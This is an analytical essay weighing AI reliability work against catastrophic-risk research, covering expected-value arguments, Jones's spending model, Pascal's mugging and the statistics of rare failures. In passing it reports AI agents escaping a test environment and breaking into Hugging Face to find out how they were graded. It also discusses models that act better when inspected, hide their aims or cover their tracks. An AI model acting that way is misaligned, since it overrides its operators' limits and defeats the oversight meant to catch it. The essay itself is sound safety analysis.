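Feedback can mislead, as well as draw money towards whatever is easiest to measure. Epic, for example, received excellent but misleading feedback on its sepsis tool before releasing it. Research on catastrophic risk also gets some feedback, because a team can instruct a model to misbehave in secret and count how often a monitoring system catches it. The two kinds of research differ in how reliable their feedback is, and this is a matter of degree that depends on how closely the test resembles the situation that matters.

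Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat better evidence as a policy goal in itself, for instance by requiring companies to report failures and by funding research on how criminals really use AI, about which surprisingly little is known. They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research could show the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The comparison supports putting catastrophic risk first at least as much, because astronomers who see a 2% chance of an impact keep studying the asteroid, even if other things are easier to observe.

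### Safety methods carry over to later systems

Critch and Krueger called it an open question whether solutions for weak systems will generalise to strong ones. Kasirzadeh is more hopeful because of the history of safety in other fields. Simple early aircraft inspections developed, over decades of learning from failures, into today's airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to correct a fault in a type of aircraft. Aviation, nuclear power, medicines and computer security each developed its own safety science, but Kasirzadeh finds three principles common to them all. Engineers build in backups so that one fault doesn't bring down the system, they monitor it continuously to catch problems and recover, and they combine technical standards with rules that change with new evidence.

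Kasirzadeh would apply this to AI through four measures:

- Any AI system used where safety or people's rights are at stake would have to undergo tests against deliberate attack, come with published documentation and handle data securely.
- A confidential database would collect near misses, as aviation's does, and sort them by underlying cause.
- Panels from several disciplines, which Kasirzadeh calls "safety science courts", would audit models, try to replicate companies' claims and publish advice.
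- Public investment would pay for open-source tools for looking inside models, attacking them in tests and monitoring them after release, so that small developers and regulators could afford to use them.

Others have already used methods from established safety fields on advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method of accident analysis from safety-critical engineering to loss of control over AI. The method treats an organisation and its machines as a set of controllers, each giving instructions and receiving reports. An analyst looks for places where an instruction could be wrong, late or missing, or where a report could mislead a controller. For the hospital assistant, the analyst would ask how a nurse would find out about a missing allergy, and for a powerful agent, how its operators would find out that it had left its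 test environment. An article in Lawfare similarly uses aviation as a safety model for the most advanced AI. The American regulator approves each new type of aeroplane before it flies, but safety also depends on rules for pilots, maintenance and passengers.

The aircraft analogy has two weak points. First, aviation learned from crashes, and even the worst crash left engineers who could apply its lessons to other aircraft, but an AI catastrophe might not. Second, a capable AI system might behave better when it is being inspected, which an aeroplane doesn't. Kasirzadeh replies briefly and rather tentatively to the objection about superintelligence, accepting that AI presents fundamentally different challenges but suggesting that the same step-by-step logic "could guide" standards for it. That is a reason to try the approach, but not much more, because its success depends on whether lessons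 from current systems still apply after a jump in capability.

Institutions seem more likely than techniques to remain useful if the kind of AI changes. A near-miss database, an inspector with legal powers and a habit of publishing failures would be useful with almost any kind of AI, while a particular test of whether a chatbot copes with spelling mistakes probably would not. So the argument that today's reliability work will help with future AI supports building a safety authority more strongly than it supports halving the error rate of today's assistant, and people who put catastrophe first often want a safety authority too.

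### Large disasters build up from ordinary failures

Writers on existential risk have usually pictured a sudden event. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies such risks, describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions from AI gradually weaken a society until something it could once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

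In a decisive catastrophe, one superintelligent system pursues a goal nobody intended and gains resources, which it uses to gain more, until nobody can stop it. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each do limited damage in some part of the economy, politics or military affairs. The damage in one part makes the others worse, and society becomes less able to recover with each new shock.

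Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER", named after its ingredients: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and the infringement of rights. It is set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices are everywhere. Fake videos and personally tailored propaganda have made it nearly impossible for the public to agree on facts. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into two rival blocs with separate technology and currencies. None of these harms has ended civilisation.

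Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that automated trading had already made unstable. People riot, and after years of disinformation they don't believe the authorities, which slows repairs. AI systems in hospitals and communications, whose errors used to be minor, begin to fail badly in such volatile conditions. Governments don't respond jointly because each is busy with its own emergency. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and the world may never recover because so many essential systems are down at once.

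One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has always recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 spread from one region to become a global emergency. The pandemic shows that trouble spreads fast, but it is a poor example of irreversible collapse because supply chains and economies recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh treats this complexity as a reason to build monitoring and early warning systems, and wants researchers to test the hypothesis with simulations. The hypothesis is coherent, but it does not yet come with an estimate of its probability.

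Safety engineers see accidents in general in a similar way. The essay *Engineering a safer world* applies the ideas of Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed the accident analysis described above. It treats loss of control more as an unfolding process, or even a vicious circle, than as a single moment. If that is right, strengthening ordinary safeguards also helps prevent catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulative risk strongly supports a broad idea of safety, which is how Kasirzadeh uses it, but it gives only modest support to making systems more reliable. Most of the damage comes from AI that does exactly what its users want, whether that is spreading persuasive propaganda, watching people or replacing workers. A more reliable system would do these things more consistently. Only the failures in hospitals and communications, late in the scenario, are failures of reliability.

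This premise is harder to defend for a system that hides its aims until it is powerful enough to act on them. Such a system would produce no ordinary failures to learn from before the disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI is likely to be caught misbehaving while it is still bad at it, and that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception.

### AI as normal technology

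Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They still expect it to change a great deal over decades, and compare it to electricity and the internet. They offer this as a worldview and a median forecast, and don't claim to have proved it.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on the difference between what a model can do and what people do with it. Someone first has to turn a new method into a product, then organisations have to adopt it, and often they have to reorganise before they benefit much. Electric generators brought little gain in productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around the production line. The need for safety slows this process further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses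 of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as who might commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most relied on simple techniques that were decades old. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years, because developers had to make each stage safe before they could collect data from the next.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that slow diffusion is the main protection against misaligned AI, because an organisation will try a system on less important decisions before letting it make important ones. The paper gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

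Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury object in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (2026) that competition is pushing AI into use faster than people can control it. Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for this possibility in 2025, when they wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption in high-stakes work and that the speed of adoption should be monitored. They also left military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in an argument that humans will stay in control.

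For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, meaning a society's capacity to take a shock, limit the damage and keep functioning. For example, a government would help schools, hospitals and power companies find and fix weaknesses in their software to defend against AI-assisted cyberattacks. It would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders to guard against biological weapons. Early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection would help however AI develops.

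Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people have powerful AI. Governments might do this by licensing developers, restricting chip exports or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This seems sensible if superintelligence is coming and might escape control, since inspectors can watch a few companies more easily than thousands. But they think it would do harm, for several reasons. With few suppliers, a flaw in one model becomes a flaw in everything built on it, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Only employees of those few companies would have the access that safety research needs. If someone stole or leaked a model, a society that had relied on keeping it secret would have no other defence ready. And as training gets cheaper, governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance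 to enforce the limits.

They also object that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they include the belief that superintelligence is imminent.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson accepts much of their economics but thinks the dangers of AI are abnormal, because new ones emerge that even developers didn't expect. Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who didn't cause them and bypasses normal lawmaking. They write that nuclear nonproliferation was extremely costly, but at least inspectors could track enriched uranium.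 AI has no such physical bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions gain a few months at most.

The 2026 essay makes two important concessions. First, attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, so slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse. Second, governments have so far done little about resilience, because it requires many agencies to work together for years. If resilience is the better policy but nobody carries it out, restrictions that delay the threat by a few months could be worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that extra time for defenders can help, and they do not strongly object to voluntary testing before release. They admit that some of the measures they favour, such as releasing open models, would make a superintelligent system harder to contain if one ever appeared.

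Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kasirzadeh about central control. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies to watch for accumulating damage, but also central international control over the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear nonproliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor are also interested in slow, social harms, but doubt that these could end civilisation. They trace harms such as growing inequality to the ordinary workings of capitalism, while Kasirzadeh's scenario depends more on cyberattackers and other hostile groups.

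### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) says that keeping AI under control without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". It also restates the central idea that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, so society needn't worry so much about how fast developers improve it.

In July 2026, hundreds of undeployed AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and got onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the test was being graded. Researchers interviewed in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) said that the leading companies were too busy racing each other and that safety was falling behind.

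In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to what can go wrong while a company is developing and testing a model, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underrated how unevenly AI improves, and so didn't foresee how quickly it would become good at hacking. They now describe control as an unsolved problem that needs money, research and changes in how companies are run, and they would make companies legally liable for what their agents do.

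They haven't changed their minds about the rest. They hold that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, and that extra money will do more good spent on controlling agents than on aligning them. They see the incidents as evidence for gradual change, because the agents were caught when they were far from causing serious harm and still bad at covering their tracks. That is some evidence, but the sample is biased, because agents that covered their tracks well would not be in it.

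The admission about testing matters more than its place in a list of corrections suggests. If a model can break into another company's computers before anyone deploys it, then slow adoption by hospitals and banks doesn't protect against it, and the speed of development matters after all. Narayanan has moved some way towards accepting this, writing in a September 2026 note that human control could break down if AI systems built their own successors with no people involved. Narayanan expects human bottlenecks to remain for now, but thinks it would be better to regulate such a closed loop than to limit computing power. By the test Narayanan and Kapoor set out in May, a rule against the loop would be at least partly an extraordinary measure, since it would restrict companies to prevent a harm that nobody has yet seen.

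## Why put catastrophic risk first?

People who put catastrophic risk first argue that an AI catastrophe could kill far more people than all faulty hospital tools combined. They add that nobody could undo such a loss, that the defences will take years to build, and that very few people are building them. Their argument needs these points too, because even an enormous danger gives a funder no reason to pay for research that can't reduce it.

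### A worked example

Economists and philosophers often compare uncertain projects by their expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people. The expected loss is 82 million lives. If a reliability programme would certainly save 10,000 lives by correcting errors in medical software, a research programme with the same budget would save more lives in expectation by removing more than one part in 8,200 of the catastrophic risk. That means lowering the risk from 1% to just under 0.9999%.

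The table shows how many lives the research programme saves in expectation under other assumptions.

| Chance of catastrophe | If r is 1% | If r is 0.01% | If r is 0.0001% | r needed to match 10,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2 million | 82,000 | 820 | 1 in 82,000 |
| 1% | 820,000 | 8,200 | 82 | 1 in 8,200 |
| 0.1% | 82,000 | 820 | 8 | 1 in 820 |
| One in a million | 82 | Under 1 | Under 1 | Impossible |

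The research programme is the better choice if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1.2 in a million. That reduction is the initial chance multiplied by r, the fraction of the risk that the programme would remove. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.1% should both fund the programme if they think r is a hundredth. But two people who agree on 10% should make opposite choices if one thinks r is a hundredth and the other thinks it is a millionth. People argue much more about how likely a catastrophe is than about how much a given piece of work would reduce that likelihood.

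The economist Gan models the reduction in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which imagines a laboratory that shifts computing power from its customers to safety research. If the chance of catastrophe is 75% when the laboratory goes at full speed, the shift lowers it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the shift lowers it to 14%. That makes r a third or more, thousands of times what the worked example needs. However, this r is the effect of a leading laboratory's whole safety effort, and it depends on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety knowledge reduces danger, which nobody has measured.

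### A loss nobody can undo

The worked example doesn't account for irreversibility. Its result would be the same if the 8.2 billion deaths were spread over a thousand separate accidents. Irreversibility matters partly because people can correct some failures after they happen. Once researchers had shown that Epic's sepsis tool missed most cases, hospitals could change it or stop using it. A funder who had paid to fix the tool in advance would have spared the patients harmed in the meantime, but somebody was likely to fix it eventually. After an extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake, so only work done beforehand could help. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later, which the example leaves out.

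In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) made an early attempt to apply the ordinary tools of safety engineering to this kind of loss. They start from a standard formula in which a risk depends on a hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. A chemical company can reduce all three by using less dangerous chemicals, building the plant far from towns and giving its workers protective clothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika then divide by people's ability to cope afterwards. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, which would make the risk limitless.

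That last step works as a warning, but dividing by zero gives an infinite answer for every existential hazard, however improbable, so the calculation can't help anyone decide whether to prioritize AI or asteroids.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's use of "nines of reliability" helps explain why catastrophic risk might come first. Engineers count the nines in a system's success rate: 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.99% is four. A system with success probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines. Most systems need only some number of nines, and a restaurant guide that is right 99% of the time is good enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no number is enough for a system that could cause an existential catastrophe, because people can't tolerate even one failure. They conclude that developers should keep adding nines.

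They also argue that each extra nine remains worth having. Suppose existential catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate. At 1% a year, a civilisation lasts 100 years on average. One more nine cuts the rate to 0.1% a year and extends the average to 1,000 years, and another extends it to 10,000. Most things bring smaller gains the more of them people have, but here each extra nine multiplies the benefit by ten.

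This depends on counting the people who would live in those extra centuries. For people alive today, going from 99% to 99.9% removes 0.9 percentage points of risk, a tenth of the reduction from 90% to 99%. The Princeton researchers expect each nine to be about as hard to achieve as the last. The argument also applies better to a steady danger than to one that falls mainly in a single period, such as the arrival of the first superintelligent systems.

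Hendrycks and Mazeika divide safety research into four areas. Robustness helps a system withstand hazards, monitoring helps people spot them, alignment makes the AI itself less hazardous, and "systemic safety" improves the organisations and society around it. They recommend familiar engineering precautions, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and preventing any single agent from controlling a whole system. They therefore want much of what people who put reliability first want, but for a different reason.

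They don't ask researchers to trace a direct path from their work to a particular disaster it would prevent. Accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes, including managers' attitudes and pressure from competitors, and work on any of these might help. This theory of accidents is sound, but it also makes it easy to describe almost any project as work on existential risk, and hard to estimate r.

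### Starting early, with few people

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety research should start before the dangerous systems exist. They give the example of the internet, whose early designers did not build in much security, which has caused problems ever since. They also cite a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that developers make about 75% of safety-critical decisions early in a system's development. Adding safety later costs more and is sometimes impossible. In a crisis, leaders also tend to use whatever ideas are already available, so someone has to develop safety ideas beforehand.

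But researchers who start early know the least about the systems they are trying to make safe. The running example in *X-Risk Analysis* is anomaly detection, which means getting a model to detect when an input is unlike anything it has seen before. The data come from programs that classify photographs, and it isn't obvious how much of this work applies to the agents of 2026.

Few people do this work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the usual source, estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety that year, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 did policy, advocacy and related work. The estimate is based on team web pages, LinkedIn profiles and some guesswork, and it is probably too low. Several readers thought its counts of technical safety researchers at Anthropic (40) and Google DeepMind (30) were too small, and one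 inferred from past revisions that the true total could be 50% to 100% higher. However, the estimate also includes groups such as the AI Now Institute that mostly study present harms.

Even 2,200 people would be a small workforce for a problem of this size. This matters because the first people to work on a problem can take the most promising projects, so later arrivals usually add less. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore suggest choosing problems by how important they are, how neglected they are and how much progress extra effort would bring. Reliability is less neglected than catastrophic risk, at least where companies already pay for it.

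Money may soon be less scarce. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of funding depended on AI companies selling shares to the public. Anthropic did so in November. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for some of it, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. But if even a few per cent reaches safety research, the field will have more trouble finding good people and projects than finding money.

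### What an economist would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much a country should spend to protect itself from extinction by AI. He starts with the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on preventing one death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person of about $85,000. Jones also points to Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people.

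In Jones's model, a society divides its income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that it will face at the end of a fixed period. If it spends an amount x, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if the society spends nothing, φ is the share of the risk that money can remove at all, and α is how quickly money removes it. The society should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption.

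For the main calculation, Jones assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which money could remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Jones gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
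|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in nearly all the others.

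The zeros occur when two numbers multiply to 1 or less. The first is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, which is about 60% of one year's GDP in the main calculation. The second is the effectiveness of spending, which Jones sets at a half for each year's GDP times ten years, or 5. The result is 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3, and the country should spend nothing. In the worked example above, a 0.1% risk could still justify a research programme. The results differ because Jones assumes even the first projects are expensive for what they achieve, so a cheap and effective one could be worth funding when the model recommends zero.

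Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even one per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. The logic is good, but the most important input is a guess, because nobody knows what share of the risk spending a year's GDP would remove. Jones draws that share evenly from 0 to 99%, so it averages about half. He also draws the risk itself evenly from 0 to 2%, so only one run in twenty has a risk below 0.1%. A sceptic who thinks such low risks are likely would get many more runs in which the best amount to spend is zero.

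Jones also weighs safety against ordinary consumption, such as cars and holidays, not against other safety work. The result therefore supports a much larger total safety budget, but not taking money from the engineers fixing the hospital assistant.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Growiec and Prettner, reaches an even higher figure. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, even on the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts the danger. But they compare a risky future with one in which the spending removes the risk completely, so their figure is the value of guaranteed safety, which nobody can provide.

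### Does the case depend on future generations?

Longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, are sympathetic to this view but think governments shouldn't act on it. Many people reject the premise. The argument would also justify cutting pensions and medical care for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would throw out any government that tried.

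Shulman and Thornley base their case on the interests of people alive today, using standard cost-benefit analysis. They consider a set of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might arrive only after ten years, they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the cost of the measures.

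Most of the money is for pandemics, though. At most $10 billion is for AI, and Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much of the benefit would come from it. On their figures, $10 billion of AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, but they give no evidence that AI research would achieve even that small a reduction. They support the reduction they assume for the whole package mainly by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

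The case for putting catastrophic risk first depends on the interests of future generations unless the danger is fairly near and its probability isn't tiny. If the probability were one in a million, or the danger were two centuries away, people alive today would gain almost nothing from reducing the risk.

### Do the probabilities have any basis?

Narayanan and Kapoor object that AI catastrophe has no track record from which to calculate odds. Shulman and Thornley accept that there has never been a global catastrophe of the size they define, but think that near-misses, statistical models and trends in technology can still guide an estimate. They admit that the figure for AI is the most speculative of their three estimates, and that in one survey AI researchers gave implausibly different answers when the question was slightly reworded. Their main defence is that the estimates needn't be accurate,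 because it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value.

That answers doubts about the size of the risk well. In the worked example, the estimated chance of catastrophe could be ten times too high and the research programme would still be the better choice if it removed 1 part in 800. It answers doubts about r much less well. Near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis give some evidence of how close the world has come to disaster, but there is no comparable evidence of how much a few million dollars of research lowers the odds of an AI catastrophe.

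Vague estimates also make it likely that the project that looks best has been overestimated, a problem statisticians call the optimizer's curse. Suppose a hundred speculative projects would each save 5,000 lives in expectation, but the estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The project with the largest overestimate may appear to save nearly 50,000, so a funder would choose it over a reliability programme that really does save 10,000. The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* uses the curse against projects justified by minute chances of affecting the far future, but the curse also applies, to a lesser degree, to any estimate of r. The sensible response is to mark down the vaguest estimates most heavily before comparing them.

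### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Expected-value reasoning can also go wrong when a very unlikely reward is large enough. In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger who claims to have magical powers and asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet in return for extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. However small a chance Pascal names, the mugger can make up for it by promising more days. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, for an expected gain of 100 days. Pascal values the money in his wallet at only one happy day and finds no flaw in the calculation, so he hands over the wallet.

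Philosophers call this willingness to give up a certain good for a tiny chance of a vast one "fanaticism". In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson describes a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Most people think choosing the research is absurd. Wilkinson agrees that it seems absurd, but argues that the ways of avoiding fanaticism are worse.

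One way is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Then a negligible difference in probability across the threshold could decide whether billions of lives count. Another is to cap the total value that can count, so that each additional good life matters less as the total rises. Whether to fund a research project today might then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, since their lives are part of the total.

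Wilkinson also describes a chain of gambles that starts with a certainty and ends with a minute chance. Each gamble has a slightly lower probability of success than the one before but a vastly better prize, so each exchange looks like a good one. Anyone who rejects the final gamble therefore has to refuse one of the exchanges along the way. Philosophers still disagree about whether to accept fanaticism or accept one of these consequences of rejecting it. In the later paper *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends the argument about ancient Egypt against recent critics.

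The case for working on AI catastrophe can avoid the problem of Pascal's mugger if it counts only people alive today. The mugger can always make handing over your money look worthwhile by promising a bigger reward, however unlikely he is to deliver it. An AI catastrophe can kill at most the 8.2 billion people now alive, so a programme that lowers its probability by less than about one in a million is worth less than saving 10,000 lives for certain. Counting future people removes that limit. With 10 quadrillion future lives at stake, a reduction of one in a trillion would be worth 10,000 lives, and almost anything might make a difference that small. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a new version of the mugging, in which a stranger in a pub asks for a pint because everyday actions have a minute chance of affecting humanity's future.

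Some defenders of AI safety answer that a 1% or 10% risk is an ordinary probability. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* compares 1% to the chance that somebody has red hair. But *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* points out that the relevant probability is the chance that safety work changes the outcome, not the chance of catastrophe. Suppose God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but that is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

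A single researcher's chance of preventing a catastrophe may be very small. If a programme of 100 people lowers the risk by 1.2 in a million, each person's share is about one in 80 million. The essay *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* replies that people act on small chances all the time. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and the aircraft can usually land safely on a second engine, but pilots still train for the failure and nobody thinks they are gullible. One pilot skipping the training would hardly change the number of crashes, but people would die if every pilot skipped it.

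The comparison with flying holds only if the small contributions add up. Airlines have decades of records showing that training and maintenance prevent crashes, while a hundred useless research projects would achieve nothing. One reader of the essay suggested that a small probability is suspicious only when someone has more or less made it up, and that one in a trillion is fine if good data support it. By that standard, r is more suspicious than the risk of an engine failure, but that is a reason to lower the estimate, not to treat it as zero.

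### Work that does nothing or backfires

Research on catastrophic risk can also increase that risk. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a funder thinks a project has a 60% chance of doing nothing, a 25% chance of removing a thousandth of a 1% extinction risk, and a 15% chance of increasing the risk by the same amount. Without the chance of harm, the project would save 20,500 lives in expectation, twice as many as the reliability programme. With it, the figure falls to 8,200, which is fewer than the reliability programme would save. Reliability work can do harm as well, but people are more likely to notice and correct it.

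Hendrycks and Mazeika were particularly concerned that safety work can backfire by making models more capable, which brings dangerous systems closer. For example, users prefer a cleverer assistant, so training a model on people's preferences may mostly make it cleverer. In 2022 they were less worried about the false sense of security that concerned Critch and Krueger, because many companies had no credible safety effort to be confident about.

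They recommend that researchers measure how much a method improves safety and how much it improves the model's general abilities. Work that improves only safety is the safest to fund. Work that improves both may still be useful, but it doesn't clearly reduce the risk, and other people will probably do it anyway. Much reliability work would fail this test, because the easiest way to halve the hospital assistant's error rate may be to use a more capable model. Teaching the assistant to flag the summaries it is unsure about would be more likely to pass.

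## Can ordinary testing rule out a rare disaster?

Engineers can measure how often the hospital assistant leaves out an allergy because the error is common enough to count. The rate of a failure that nobody has seen is harder to estimate. If a company tests a model 10,000 times for a dangerous behaviour and never observes it, the behaviour may be impossible, or it may happen once in 20,000 uses. Statisticians can calculate how strongly a clean test record counts against a failure, but the evidence is very weak for the rarest ones.

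### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians take as their upper limit the value of p that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

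By the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, it is about 4.6/n.

The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. A surgeon who has operated on 300 patients and lost none can say with 95% confidence only that the risk of death is below 1 in 100. Drug companies also use it for side effects that never appeared in their trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

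The rule is much more worrying for AI because models are used so often. By this rule, a model that passes ten thousand tests without a failure could still fail in up to 3 of every 10,000 uses. If people use it a billion times a day, that is up to 300,000 failures a day. The company would need three billion clean tests to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

The bound is a limit, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use such bounds to be cautious can make worse decisions. A funder who put 3 in 10,000 into an expected-value calculation would be treating something close to the worst case as the average. The paper recommends starting from what people already know about the system and then reporting the full range of uncertainty.

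With a new kind of system, people may know very little beforehand, and there is no neutral way to represent ignorance. If a statistician begins by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the expected failure rate after 10,000 tests without a failure is about 1 in 10,000. Another standard starting assumption gives about 1 in 20,000. At a billion uses a day, the two estimates differ by about 50,000 failures a day, and the test results can't show which is better.

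### One failure in a billion hours

By the rule of three, engineers would need about three billion failure-free hours of testing to show that an aircraft system meets the regulators' target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. That is about 340,000 years for a single copy, or 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night. If one copy failed during the test, the engineers would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

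In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA looked for ways around this problem and found none. They first considered predicting a program's future reliability from how much rarer failures become as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, but on fewer than one in a thousand after they had removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reduce the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight to one in a billion. The 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years.

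They also considered redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the aircraft follows the majority. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs (3p², where p is the failure rate of one version). At one run per second, the aircraft would go more than 90 million hours between failures, and nobody would have to test for that long. But if all three versions fail on the same inputs, the aircraft will fail about every 280 hours, the same as with one version.

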